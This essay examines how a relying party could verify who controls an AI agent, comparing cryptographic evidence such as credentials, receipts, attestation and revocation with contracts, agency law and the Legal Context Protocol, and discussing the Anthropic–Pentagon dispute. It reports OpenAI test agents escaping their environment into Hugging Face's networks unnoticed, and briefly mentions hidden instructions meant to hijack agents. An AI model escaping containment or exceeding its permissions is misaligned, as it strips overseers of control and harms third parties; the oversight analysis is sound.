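# Proving who controls an AI agent: cryptographic evidence and contractual assurances

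## What it means to control an AI agent, and what a proof would have to show

An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks for someone by using other software, for example to send messages, fill in forms, query databases and make payments. When one organisation's agent sends a request to another organisation, the recipient (the relying party) has to decide whether to act on it. Usually the relying party has only contractual assurance, which is a promise in a contract, policy or certification about how somebody will run the agent. It can enforce that promise after a breach. Proof of control is the proposal to replace some of these promises with evidence that the relying party can check without trusting the word of the company that runs the agent. The evidence would cover who is responsible for the agent, what it may do and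 whether it kept to its limits.

Take a buyer, Alder, that has handed its routine purchasing to an agent. The agent may spend up to 12,000 euros per order and 20,000 euros per day, and only with three named suppliers. One morning it sends an order for 9,000 euros of goods to one of the three, Birch, which has never dealt with it before. Before Birch ships anything it would like to know:

- who stands behind the agent;
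- what the agent may do;
- what software is acting;
- whether the agent's limits held;
- who can stop it.

Birch can confirm almost none of this from the order itself. The order carries Alder's name, but anyone could have typed it. The 9,000 euros are under the limit per order, but Birch can check that only if it knows the limit. The daily limit is harder to check because it depends on orders that Birch never sees. If the agent has already spent 12,000 euros with another supplier that morning, this order brings the day's total to 21,000.

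Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, posed the general question in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): who or what is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction, and how would anyone confirm it? A low-technology answer is to be careful. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, advises the receiving side to check the operator's signature, then the customer's permission, and then to apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh "are you sure?" before anything irreversible. None of these checks concerns the software inside the agent, since the receiver's limits are supposed to hold even if someone has hijacked it. Birch can copy much of this, and can also telephone Alder's purchasing office before it ships a first order.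 But the purpose of using agents is to place many orders without telephone calls, and even with a cap on its side, Birch still would not know whether Alder will accept the bill.

### Four kinds of control

Several parties can control the same agent at once, in different ways. Suppose Alder rents the agent from a software company instead of running it itself. That company is the operator, the party that runs the agent's software and manages its keys, tools and instructions. The operator pays a model provider to use a language model. Alder remains the principal, because the agent acts on Alder's behalf and gets its authority from Alder.

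Alder holds the legal authority, and its management can withdraw it without any change to the software. If Alder ends the arrangement on Friday and the operator forgets to remove the agent's permissions, the agent will keep placing orders on Saturday.

An agent signs its messages with a private key, a secret number probably stored on the operator's servers or with a cloud company the operator uses. Alder may never have held this key. Anyone who copies it can send orders that Birch cannot tell from the agent's own.

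The operator can also change the agent or switch it off. *VET Your Agent* (2025) argues that when people leave personal agents running on someone else's machines, the host can silently alter an agent's outputs, swap its model or impersonate it. Much the same argument applies to Alder, which can instruct the operator not to do these things but cannot easily check whether the operator has obeyed.

An agent's operator relies on a model provider, which can alter the agent's behaviour without touching its keys or permissions. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* describes a community whose votes on policy count for little because a single provider can push model updates, tweak constraints or override decisions. a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies and recommends blockchains as the remedy, but its point about providers doesn't depend on that remedy.

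So a valid signature on the order gives Birch direct evidence of only one of the four, the use of a key, and Birch has to infer the other three. That inference would be fairly safe if Alder ran its own model on its own servers and guarded its own keys, but it gets weaker with every function that Alder rents.

Putting all four in one company does not remove the difficulty either. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on the incident, no human knew of this or approved it. The models were running on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so staff could have shut them down as a last resort, but that power was of little use while nobody noticed what the agents were doing. Birch should therefore want to know whether anyone is watching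 the agent, as well as whether an off switch exists.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and credentials

The technical proposals use a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a hash that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If Alder's agent hashes the full text of its order and someone later changes 9,000 euros to 9,900, the hash of the altered text won't match the original hash. A hash hides its input only when the input is hard to guess. Someone who sees the hash of a bare price can hash every whole-euro amount up to 12,000 in well under a second and look for the match.

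A key pair is two numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign an order *m*, the agent's software computes a signature *s* = Sign(*private key*, *m*), in practice from the hash of *m*. Birch then computes Verify(*public key*, *m*, *s*). The result is "valid" only if someone signed exactly this *m* with the matching private key.

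Proof, a company that sells identity checks, has built a product on that property. In its x401 protocol, the customer's wallet, an app that holds the customer's keys, signs the terms of a purchase, and the agent only carries the signed request to the seller. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient on the way, the signature fails, according to the company's announcement, PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but any sound signature scheme would detect such a change. A valid signature doesn't show who used the key, or whether that person understood what they were signing.

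Birch needs a credential that connects the key with Alder. A credential is a statement about the holder of a key, signed by an issuer and valid until a set date. For example, a bank or a company register might sign a statement that the holder of a certain public key acts for Alder until 31 December. Birch checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date. It also sends the agent a fresh random number to sign, which shows that the other end has the private key now and is not replaying an old message. Birch still has to trust the issuer. It may also hold a credential for the issuer from a higher authority, but the chain must end in a key, an issuer or a chip that nothing else certifies. Engineers call this the root of trust.

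All this is authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorisation is the separate matter of whether they may make it. An order for 15,000 euros from Alder's agent, with valid credentials, passes authentication but still exceeds Alder's limit. Conversely, a gift voucher authorises a purchase without identifying anyone. Existing login systems are much better at authentication than authorisation. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, an article in the identity industry's trade press, describes a gap between identity and authority, in which systems that can tell who is logging in now have to establish what an agent may do and who gave it that power. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov raised the same worry at Authenticate 2026, the FIDO Alliance's conference. He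 was concerned about agents that present a valid passkey (a key pair that replaces a password) when nobody has verified the specific intent behind the request. These sources have an interest in selling a solution, but the distinction is an old one in computer security and does not depend on them.

### What evidence would answer Birch

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the shared systems outside an agent that could make its dealings with others safer. The paper compares these systems to traffic lights and roundabouts, and training an agent to follow instructions to training drivers. Proof of control belongs with the shared systems, and three items in the catalogue bear directly on Birch's questions.

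They call the first of these identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as registration plates link cars to people. The link is necessary because AI agents are not legal entities, so a person or company has to answer for them. The identity can stay private. A trusted intermediary might hold Alder's name and release it only for legal action, or the agent might reveal only that some real person is responsible for it. But if Birch is shipping on credit, it will want the name. The link also has to be hard to remove. Chan and colleagues note that people can strip identity data from a file's metadata and can sometimes remove watermarks.

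Certification in this scheme covers making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has allowed it. The claims apply to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history, so a certificate that the operator's purchasing product can enforce spending limits does not establish that Alder's copy has the limit switched on. An agent ID is a container that identifies the instance and carries its certificates, so that Birch has one thing to look up.

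Birch's question about software is the hardest to answer from a distance. Suppose Alder ran an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters anyone may download) on its own machines, without the operator. Having the model and the machines still would not prove that the approved model ran unmodified or that the required policies governed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes a statement from the security vendor OPAQUE that makes this argument. The gap is real, although OPAQUE has a commercial interest in pointing it out. Its product for this gap relies on attestation, which is a statement signed by hardware about which software is running on it. Birch might reasonably not care about the gap for a prepaid order of 9,000 euros, but care a good deal if it were giving the agent access to its own stock system.

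To show that the limits held, somebody has to produce a record that the agent could not write to suit itself. The natural place for it is an enforcement point, a component that every order must pass through and that can refuse an order. It could issue a receipt, a signed record of one decision, for each order it lets through. For the daily limit it must add up the amounts *a* of all the orders that day and check that

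*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ 20,000.

Alder will not want to show Birch what it buys from Birch's competitors. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data, could in principle establish the inequality without disclosing the individual amounts. But if an order can bypass the enforcement point, the recorded orders can add up to less than 20,000 when the true total is higher, and the proof will be valid but misleading. Completeness of the record is therefore a separate requirement, and signing each receipt does not help to meet it.

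Evidence about stopping the agent can mislead in a similar way. Alder might cancel the agent's credential before it expires (revocation) or instruct the operator to shut the agent down. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft, separates events that software often treats as one. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, the body that develops the internet's protocols, so the draft carries no endorsement. In the sequence it describes, a policy component decides that an activity must stop, an issuer sends the instruction, a channel carries it, and an enforcement point receives and verifies it, then applies it, refuses it or fails. An observer may or may not see the effect. If the operator's log shows "stop sent", Birch knows only that the instruction was sent, and the agent may still be sending out orders.

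The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has ten principles, including least privilege (no more power than the task needs), traceable identity, auditability, runtime assurance and interruptibility, which are close to what Birch wants to know. But even if Alder and Birch agree on these principles, Alder could assemble excellent evidence that Birch's system cannot read, which is why there is interest in a standard. Chan and colleagues note that a company can benefit from tools to oversee and undo its own agents' actions even if few others have them, while agent IDs are useless unless other parties recognise them.

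### Where the phrase comes from

"Proof of control" had a narrow technical meaning before anyone applied it to AI agents. *Controller Documents 1.0* (2024), a draft from the web standards body W3C, requires anyone who claims to control a digital identifier to be able to prove it, which they can do by signing a fresh random number. Some identity engineers have since extended the phrase to cover the party behind an agent. In LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *verifiable trust infrastructure*, an AI agent uses credentials to give proof of control by an individual or an organisation. That would answer Birch's question about who stands behind the agent but leave the others open.

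Patchwork's *Michael Casey*, a short biography of the Advanced AI Society's chairman, describes the society as a non-profit that supports builders of an internet in which enterprises and individuals have proof of control over their data and AI agents. This proof protects owners by assuring them that they control their agents and data. Casey also founded H2H, an events company that promotes proofs of human authority for agents.

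Tricia Wang, the society's chief executive, focuses on what outsiders can check. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports her argument that human approval of each action will not keep up with trillions of transactions, so machines must do the monitoring, and the question is whose machines. At present people rely on the AI companies to contain their own agents ("trust me, bro") or on a third party such as METR, which evaluates AI systems. Wang would instead require agents to verify that they are authorised for what they are doing, with tools such as distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, and would prevent them from falsifying their own logs. Her contrast with current practice seems somewhat overdrawn, because somebody must still issue the credentials and make the chips. But her proposal would change what outsiders have to trust and let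 more people do the checking.

LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026) announced the launch of the society's Proof-of-Control v0.1 at an online event on 23 September 2026. LF Decentralized Trust is the arm of the Linux Foundation, an open-source software organisation, that hosts blockchain and digital identity work. A search in early October found no public text of the specification, and the announcement is the only first-hand account of its contents. It describes an open standard for "tamper-evident evidence that an agent stayed within its given controls", linked to a known operator, across six domains: provenance, privacy, portability, authorization, identity and security. The mechanism generates the evidence as the agent acts, and any third party can verify it without having privileged access or relying on the operator's account.

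The announcement does not define the six domains, list the fields of a conforming record, or specify which signatures count and who may issue them. Under the one-sentence definition, the operator is known, but Birch is mainly interested in the principal, and in the example these are different companies. None of the six domains is about stopping an agent, though the full text may cover that under another heading. "Tamper-evident" means only that later changes to a record will show, so a record can still contain entries that were false when the agent's software wrote them.

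*How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?* describes Proof-of-Control second-hand, saying that it ranks evidence from self-verifiable (lowest) through independently verifiable to cryptographically verifiable (highest). This account comes from insumermodel, which sells access checks based on cryptocurrency wallets and places its own product at the highest level. There is no sign that anyone independent has confirmed that placement.

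The Linux Foundation's hosting of the Proof-of-Control standard should count for little as evidence that the standard works. Roberts anticipates the objection that the standard is a self-serving proposal from a group with many blockchain figures in it. He answers by pointing to the society's advisers, who include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and above all to the fact that the Linux Foundation houses the first version. The announcement, however, specifies that Proof-of-Control is a community lab. LF Decentralized Trust's *Incubate, build, and explore the path* explains that anyone can propose a lab by filling out a form, which lab stewards then review, and that labs spare early work the demanding approval a full project needs. The conditions for a proposal concern the lab's scope and name, and LF Decentralized Trust encourages proposers to find a sponsor. This is a sensible way to start,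 but it is not a technical review. The announced speakers did include the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, so the interest reaches the top of the organisation.

Roberts, writing on 5 October, twelve days after the launch, names no company that has adopted the standard and no outside test of it, but it is too early to conclude anything from that. In August, the Linux Foundation announced its support for a rival specification, TRACE, for hardware-backed records of what agents did. By then, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) had proposed another rival format for signed records of agents' actions, again as an Internet-Draft.

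The American standards agency NIST is also considering what its role should be. Biometric Update reports from the same conference that NIST received around 650 responses to a concept paper on agent identity, and that most respondents prefer adapting existing protocols to inventing new ones. NIST is starting with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing that someone has delegated power to them. It remains unsettled which evidence a relying party should demand and when, though Birch suggests some candidates.

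| Birch's question | Contractual assurance | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the agent? | A named party that accepts responsibility for its orders | A credential that ties the agent's key to Alder |
| What may it do? | Agreed terms on who may order what | A signed grant of powers from Alder, or Alder's signature on the exact order |
| What software is acting? | The operator's promise about models and versions, or an audit | Attestation by the hardware |
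| Did the limits hold? | A right to inspect records, and liability for a breach | Receipts from an enforcement point, or a zero-knowledge proof that the policy was met |
| Who can stop it? | A duty to shut the agent down on notice | Revocation of the credential, with evidence that the stop took effect |

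## The case for contracts, liability and insurance

Companies traded through clerks, brokers and ordering software long before anyone proposed cryptographic proof of control. A supplier that takes an order from a customer's purchasing clerk relies on the employer to pay, and on a court to make the employer pay if necessary, so it does not check whether the clerk followed instructions. The case for contracts is that most of this carries over to AI agents. Birch mainly wants to avoid losing 9,000 euros, so if Alder has to pay regardless of what its agent does, Birch needs to know rather little about the agent.

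### What Alder and Birch would sign

The most useful clause in a supply agreement would specify which orders Alder must honour. For example, Alder could promise to pay for every order up to 12,000 euros that carries a valid signature from its agent's key, even if the agent did not follow Alder's instructions. A larger order would bind Alder only if a named buyer confirmed it.

Birch then doesn't need to know the day's total, because Alder owes Birch the money even if an order breaks Alder's daily limit. The clause puts the loss on Alder, which chose the agent and can add up its orders. It requires no zero-knowledge proof, and Alder discloses nothing about its other purchases. Birch would phone Alder about an order for 15,000 euros.

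In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises payment providers and merchants that the parties should define the type of transaction, the amounts, the permitted merchants and the timing. They should also state how much discretion the agent has where the user specified nothing. Goodwin recommends keeping a retrievable record of what the customer reviewed and authorised, because a voice prompt or a checkbox is not enough.

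The other clauses deal with cases where the promise to pay is not enough. Alder would give warranties, which are statements of fact that entitle Birch to damages if they are false. It might warrant that the agent acts on its behalf, that only the operator holds the signing key and that the spending limits are switched on. Birch would normally have to show only that a statement was untrue and cost it money, not that Alder was careless.

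Birch needs audit rights to find out whether a warranty was true. After a suspicious order, it could inspect the agent's logs itself or send an accountant who is sworn to secrecy and reports only whether the limits were on. The accountant serves roughly the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof. Each check is slower and far more expensive, but the accountant can also ask why a log has a gap.

A duty to report incidents determines when the risk passes from Alder to Birch. Alder might have to tell Birch within four hours of learning that someone has copied the key or that the agent is ignoring its limits. Alder pays for the orders Birch accepted before the notice, and Birch ships at its own risk afterwards.

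An indemnity covers claims by outsiders. If a runaway agent buys up Birch's stock and Birch then fails to deliver to another customer, Alder reimburses Birch for what it has to pay that customer. Alder would probably insist on a liability cap, say 50,000 euros a year on top of the price of the goods, since an agent can do damage much faster than a clerk. Insurance helps ensure that the money is available if Alder cannot pay, although an insurer may want evidence of its own before it covers an agent.

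Alder would need matching promises from the operator. If Alder pays Birch for an order that broke the daily limit, it will want to recover the money from the operator, whose software should have refused the order. But software companies commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid over the past year, so Alder may have promised Birch much more than the operator has promised Alder.

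### When the agent's order binds Alder

Now suppose there is no supply agreement. The agent sends Birch an order for 15,000 euros, 3,000 above its limit. Birch doesn't know about the limit and ships the order, and Alder refuses to pay.

If the law of a US state governs the order, the starting point is probably the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that US states have widely adopted with minor variations, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 provides that electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual reviewed what they did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can "probably" bind the people who use them, including when both sides use agents. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took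 part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

These rules establish that software can make a contract, but they leave open whether Alder's software made this one for Alder. There are two ways to approach that question.

A court could treat the agent as a tool. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. The order would then be Alder's own, much as if Alder had typed it, and the 12,000 limit would be an internal setting that failed. Alder would probably have to pay unless Birch knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. UETA has a rule about errors, which the slide deck *Delegating to Machines* summarises, but it protects individuals who had no chance to correct a mistake, so it is unlikely to help a company like Alder.

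Alternatively, a court could borrow the law that governs human agents. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, which here stops at 12,000 euros. Apparent authority exists when the other side reasonably believes the agent has the power, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did rather than to the agent's claims about itself.

Under this approach, the result depends on the history between the companies. If Alder opened an account for the agent on Birch's website and paid for earlier orders of 14,000 euros without complaint, Birch has a good argument for apparent authority. If Alder had told Birch about the limit, Birch has almost no argument. Birch's position is also weak if it has only a first order with Alder's name on it. Alder can still ratify the order, which means adopting it afterwards, and may do so simply by keeping the goods once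 it knows the facts.

Birch also cannot recover its loss from the agent, because a program has no money. A person who claims an authority they do not have is generally liable for the loss, but with a program, Birch would have to persuade a court that the operator had vouched for the agent's authority.

English law has no equivalent of section 14. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that sales made by AI systems have to rely on agency principles instead, and that the contract binds only if the agent acts within its actual or apparent authority. On that view, Birch would have to prove the agent's authority before claiming the 15,000 euros, whereas on the American view, which treats the agent as a tool, Alder would have to explain why its own order should not bind it. Pinsent Masons warns that authority may be hard to establish afterwards if the chain of delegation is long, and advises retailers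 to cover authority, ratification and liability in their standard terms.

It is uncertain which approach courts will take. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) reported that courts had yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* attributes the difficulty to doctrines developed for human acts such as browsing and clicking, which agents spread across time and several pieces of software. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman predicts that courts will use existing doctrines anyway, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. McCormack heads the association, which sells arbitration as an alternative to courts. Still, the uncertainty gives Alder and Birch good reason to settle the matter in writing, which they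 are free to do whatever the default rule turns out to be.

### What a court can do that a proof cannot

Suppose the agent needs 15,000 euros of steel, which is over its limit per order, so it sends two orders of 7,500. Each is below that limit, and together they are below the daily limit of 20,000. Every signature is valid, and a proof that the agent met its policy would be valid too. A court can consider facts that nobody thought to put in the policy, such as what Alder and Birch meant by "order", whether the limit was there so that a person would review large purchases, and whether Birch could see that the two orders were parts of one purchase. It may still decide that Alder has to pay.

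The theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s, explains why such gaps are normal. Parties can't foresee every event, describing the ones they do foresee is expensive, and they can't prove some facts to a judge. So every real contract leaves some cases open. The theory therefore focuses on who holds the residual rights of control, the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. Judges also fill gaps with general standards such as good faith and reasonableness. A machine-readable policy has the same gaps, since the people who write it have no better foresight, but it has no one to fill them.

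Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, make the corresponding argument about smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction automatically when set conditions hold. Every computer in the network has to reach the same result, so the program's terms can't be open to interpretation. A smart contract can carry out "If the goods arrive by Friday, release 9,000 euros", provided that someone feeds in the arrival date, but it can't carry out "Use best efforts to deliver by Friday". Nick Szabo, who coined the term in 1994, intended to leave room for judgment. By Fisher and McCormack's account, his design included arbitrators, and he wanted outside enforcement as a backstop.

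Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell had similarly argued in *Contracts Ex Machina* (2017) that contract law exists to deal with grievances after the event rather than to make sure that people perform. This seems to me the main strength of the position. If Birch has shipped 15,000 euros of made-to-order parts that it can resell for only 5,000, it needs 10,000 euros to cover its loss. Evidence about the agent may help Birch recover that sum, but only if somebody has a duty to pay it.

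The same theory also supports the use of proofs, however. It distinguishes facts that the parties can observe from facts that they can verify to a third party, and a contract can usefully depend only on the second kind. Birch can't sensibly write "Alder shall run the approved version of the software" into an agreement if nobody could establish which version ran. Better evidence would make such promises worth writing. And for a plain numerical limit like 12,000 euros, few people would prefer a judge's interpretation to a program that blocks any order above it.

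### The Legal Context Protocol

Supporters of contracts also have a technical proposal, the Legal Context Protocol, which lets an agent find the terms of a deal, record which terms applied and learn where a dispute would go. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit that administers private dispute resolution, and the software company Integra Ledger launched it on 24 June 2026. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) reproduces the press release, which lists 17 founding contributors, including Google, IBM and the payments company Circle.

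To meet the basic requirement, Birch would put a file called legal-context.json at a fixed place on its website. *The Standard*, from the draft Legal Context Protocol, requires only one field in that file, the address of a document containing Birch's terms. Everything else is optional, and the protocol's overview of the pre-launch draft, version 1.4, arranges it in four levels.

At Level 1, Alder's agent can find the terms, and going ahead with the purchase counts as implicit consent. At Level 2, Birch also publishes a hash of the terms, *h* = SHA-256(*terms*), and the parties attach it to the transaction. At Level 3, the buyer's key signs *h*, the details of the agreement and the time. Level 4 adds a method for resolving disputes, the jurisdiction, a contact for claims and optional arrangements such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

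The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how this works in a purchase. The agent retrieves the terms and checks them against the hash the seller quoted. If they match and the agent accepts them, the hash goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If Birch later produces a version with a stricter returns policy, Alder can hash both documents and show which one matches the hash in the payment record.

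That would remove one common argument from a lawsuit, but it would not decide who wins. The AAA says the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* states that there is no binding legal authority on whether an agent's purchase at Level 1 commits its principal. Even a Level 3 signature does not resolve every question of authority.

Alder would set its spending limit in what the draft calls a buyer policy. Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests caps on what an agent may commit to, and thresholds above which a human must approve before the agent's software uses the signing key. If the software worked, it would not sign an order for 15,000 euros without that approval. The suggested defaults would also send any first purchase from a new counterparty to a human, so the 9,000 euro order to Birch would need approval too. The checks use structured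 fields such as the amount and the jurisdiction, and ignore the free text of the terms, where someone could hide instructions meant to hijack the agent.

But buyers normally keep their policies private. If the check failed and the 15,000 euro order went out, Birch would have strong evidence that Alder's key had accepted Birch's terms, but would still not know that the limit was 12,000 euros.

The sponsors have something to gain. The AAA earns its income from disputes, Integra Ledger sells software for this kind of record, and the praise in the press release comes from the founding contributors. But others have also proposed making recourse machine-readable. IETF's *Agent Contestability Bindings* (2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a way to attach a verifiable record to an agent's action showing how to contest it, so that nobody can later substitute a different route. It too disclaims establishing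 legal enforceability or showing that the dispute forum is independent.

### Where promises run out

All of this comes into play after the harm. A court can award Birch the price of lost goods, but it can't make leaked customer data secret again. Desai (2026) argues in a law review article that software engineering can do better than the law here. In a client-server system, one program sends requests and another decides whether to carry them out, an architecture Desai considers arguably stronger than the discipline that agency law imposes on a human agent. Birch's server can refuse to release a file, whereas the law can only give a person reasons not to take it.

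Contracts also deter less when breaches are hard to see. Let *L* be the loss from a breach, *C* the liability cap and *q* the probability that the victim discovers the breach, proves it and collects. The party in breach should then expect to pay

*q* × min(*L*, *C*).

If the loss is 100,000 euros, liability is capped at 50,000 and the chance of being caught, *q*, is one in five, the expected payment is 10,000 euros, a tenth of the damage. Raising the cap helps only a little if *q* stays low, and even with no cap the expected payment would be just 20,000. Audit rights raise *q* somewhat. The proofs in the following sections might raise it a lot, and I think this is the best reason for someone who believes in contracts to be interested in those proofs.

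The cost of going to court also lowers *q*. Few companies will sue across a border over 9,000 euros. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* concedes that resolving disputes after a failure is uneconomic for frequent, low-value transactions. It suggests that a trusted intermediary could compare what the seller promised with what it delivered.

Contracts are even harder to rely on between strangers. Published terms can create a contract between companies that have never met, but it offers little protection if one of them does not exist. Fisher and McCormack warn that agents can create false identities in bulk and accept terms that nobody intends to honour. If an agent harms someone outside any transaction, as when OpenAI's test agents entered Hugging Face's networks, the victim has no negotiated spending limit or indemnity to rely on.

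Card payments show that contracts can work well between strangers who deal through an intermediary, but someone still needs proof. Shop and customer have no prior agreement with each other, but each has one with a bank in the card network, and the network's rules decide who bears the loss from a disputed charge. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the merchant ultimately bears it unless it can produce sufficient evidence that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated. The firm expects merchants to block agents' payments if there is no accepted way to supply that evidence. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* adds that showing a transaction was authenticated may not be enough, because a later dispute can depend on what the agent had the power to do.

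### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a dispute with a customer for its models, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The dispute is a useful test because it involved both questions of fact and a disagreement over terms.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the account Anthropic gave in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the contract under negotiation was worth $200 million and that the Pentagon rejected any limits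 imposed by a private contractor.

The government went further than changing supplier and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each label in a different court, and Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down on 27 August 2026. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, and that the government was retaliating against criticism.

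The appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorised by contract. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant under this statute.

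Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

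Verification could have settled whether Anthropic was able to change a model after delivery. The department could have kept a hash of the version it had tested, required hardware evidence that this version was running, and allowed no update without its own signature. The department might not have needed cryptography to settle the question. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's finding that the department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" if given the chance to respond.

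Hashes would have done less to address the fear that persuaded the appeals court. Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and a hash would confirm only that the model still had whatever restrictions it arrived with. The department could test the model on the tasks it cared about, but nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave on untested tasks. Evidence about the current version also wouldn't show what Anthropic might build into the next one. A contract could address part of that problem, for instance by giving the department a right to keep the old version.

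Evidence could also have shown Anthropic that the department was respecting the two restrictions. But the department had not accepted them, so there was no agreed limit to check. Even if it had, the parties would still have needed to define mass surveillance precisely enough for a machine to detect it.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the contract's terms. "All lawful uses" lets the customer decide every lawful case that the contract does not mention, while a usage policy reserves some of those decisions for the supplier. In the theory of incomplete contracts, the rights to make such decisions are called residual rights of control, and no proof about software can allocate them. Parties who can't agree on terms usually don't deal with each other, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. The department went further and blacklisted Anthropic, which says this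 has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

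## The case for signed delegation

The 15,000 euro order was hard to resolve largely because Birch did not know what Alder had allowed its agent to do. Supporters of signed delegation would have Alder write the permission down, sign it and let the agent present it with every order. Birch could then follow a chain of signatures from a known person or company to the software that placed the order before shipping it. Supporters argue that most of the parts already exist, because people have been giving software limited access to their accounts for years.

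### Extending the login systems

The usual standard for such access is OAuth 2.0. Suppose you want an online calendar to show your flight times. You log in at the airline's website and approve the calendar's request. The calendar then receives an access token, a piece of data that lets it read your itinerary without your password. The token keeps working while you are offline, which an agent also needs. OpenID Connect adds a way to identify people. A company that manages logins (an OpenID provider) signs an ID token containing facts about the person who has just logged in, and other websites accept the token because they trust the provider.

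*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both standards to agents, so that outsiders can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it needs.

At Alder, the head of purchasing would first log in to the company's OpenID provider, which would issue its usual ID token for her.

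She then registers the agent with the same provider. Applications already register under OAuth, and South and colleagues adapt that procedure so that the provider records the agent as her delegate. This produces an agent-ID token, which holds at least a unique identifier and can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations. In one of their examples, a diagnostic agent that reads only text logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a video assessment it cannot process, and the doctor overlooks the caveat in its diagnosis. If the agent's credentials had listed the limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a human for review.

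Finally she signs a delegation token, which authorises this agent to act for her within stated limits. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent. The delegation token is the new part of the design. In ordinary OAuth the user clicks "allow" and a server issues the token, whereas here she needs her own signing key. Birch also needs some way to tell that the key is hers, since an ID token does not normally contain the user's key.

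Another problem is that an ordinary ID token names the one application it is meant for and usually expires quickly, while Alder wants a grant that lasts for months. Birch would have to ask the provider for current information about the head of purchasing or accept a longer-lived credential in place of her ID token.

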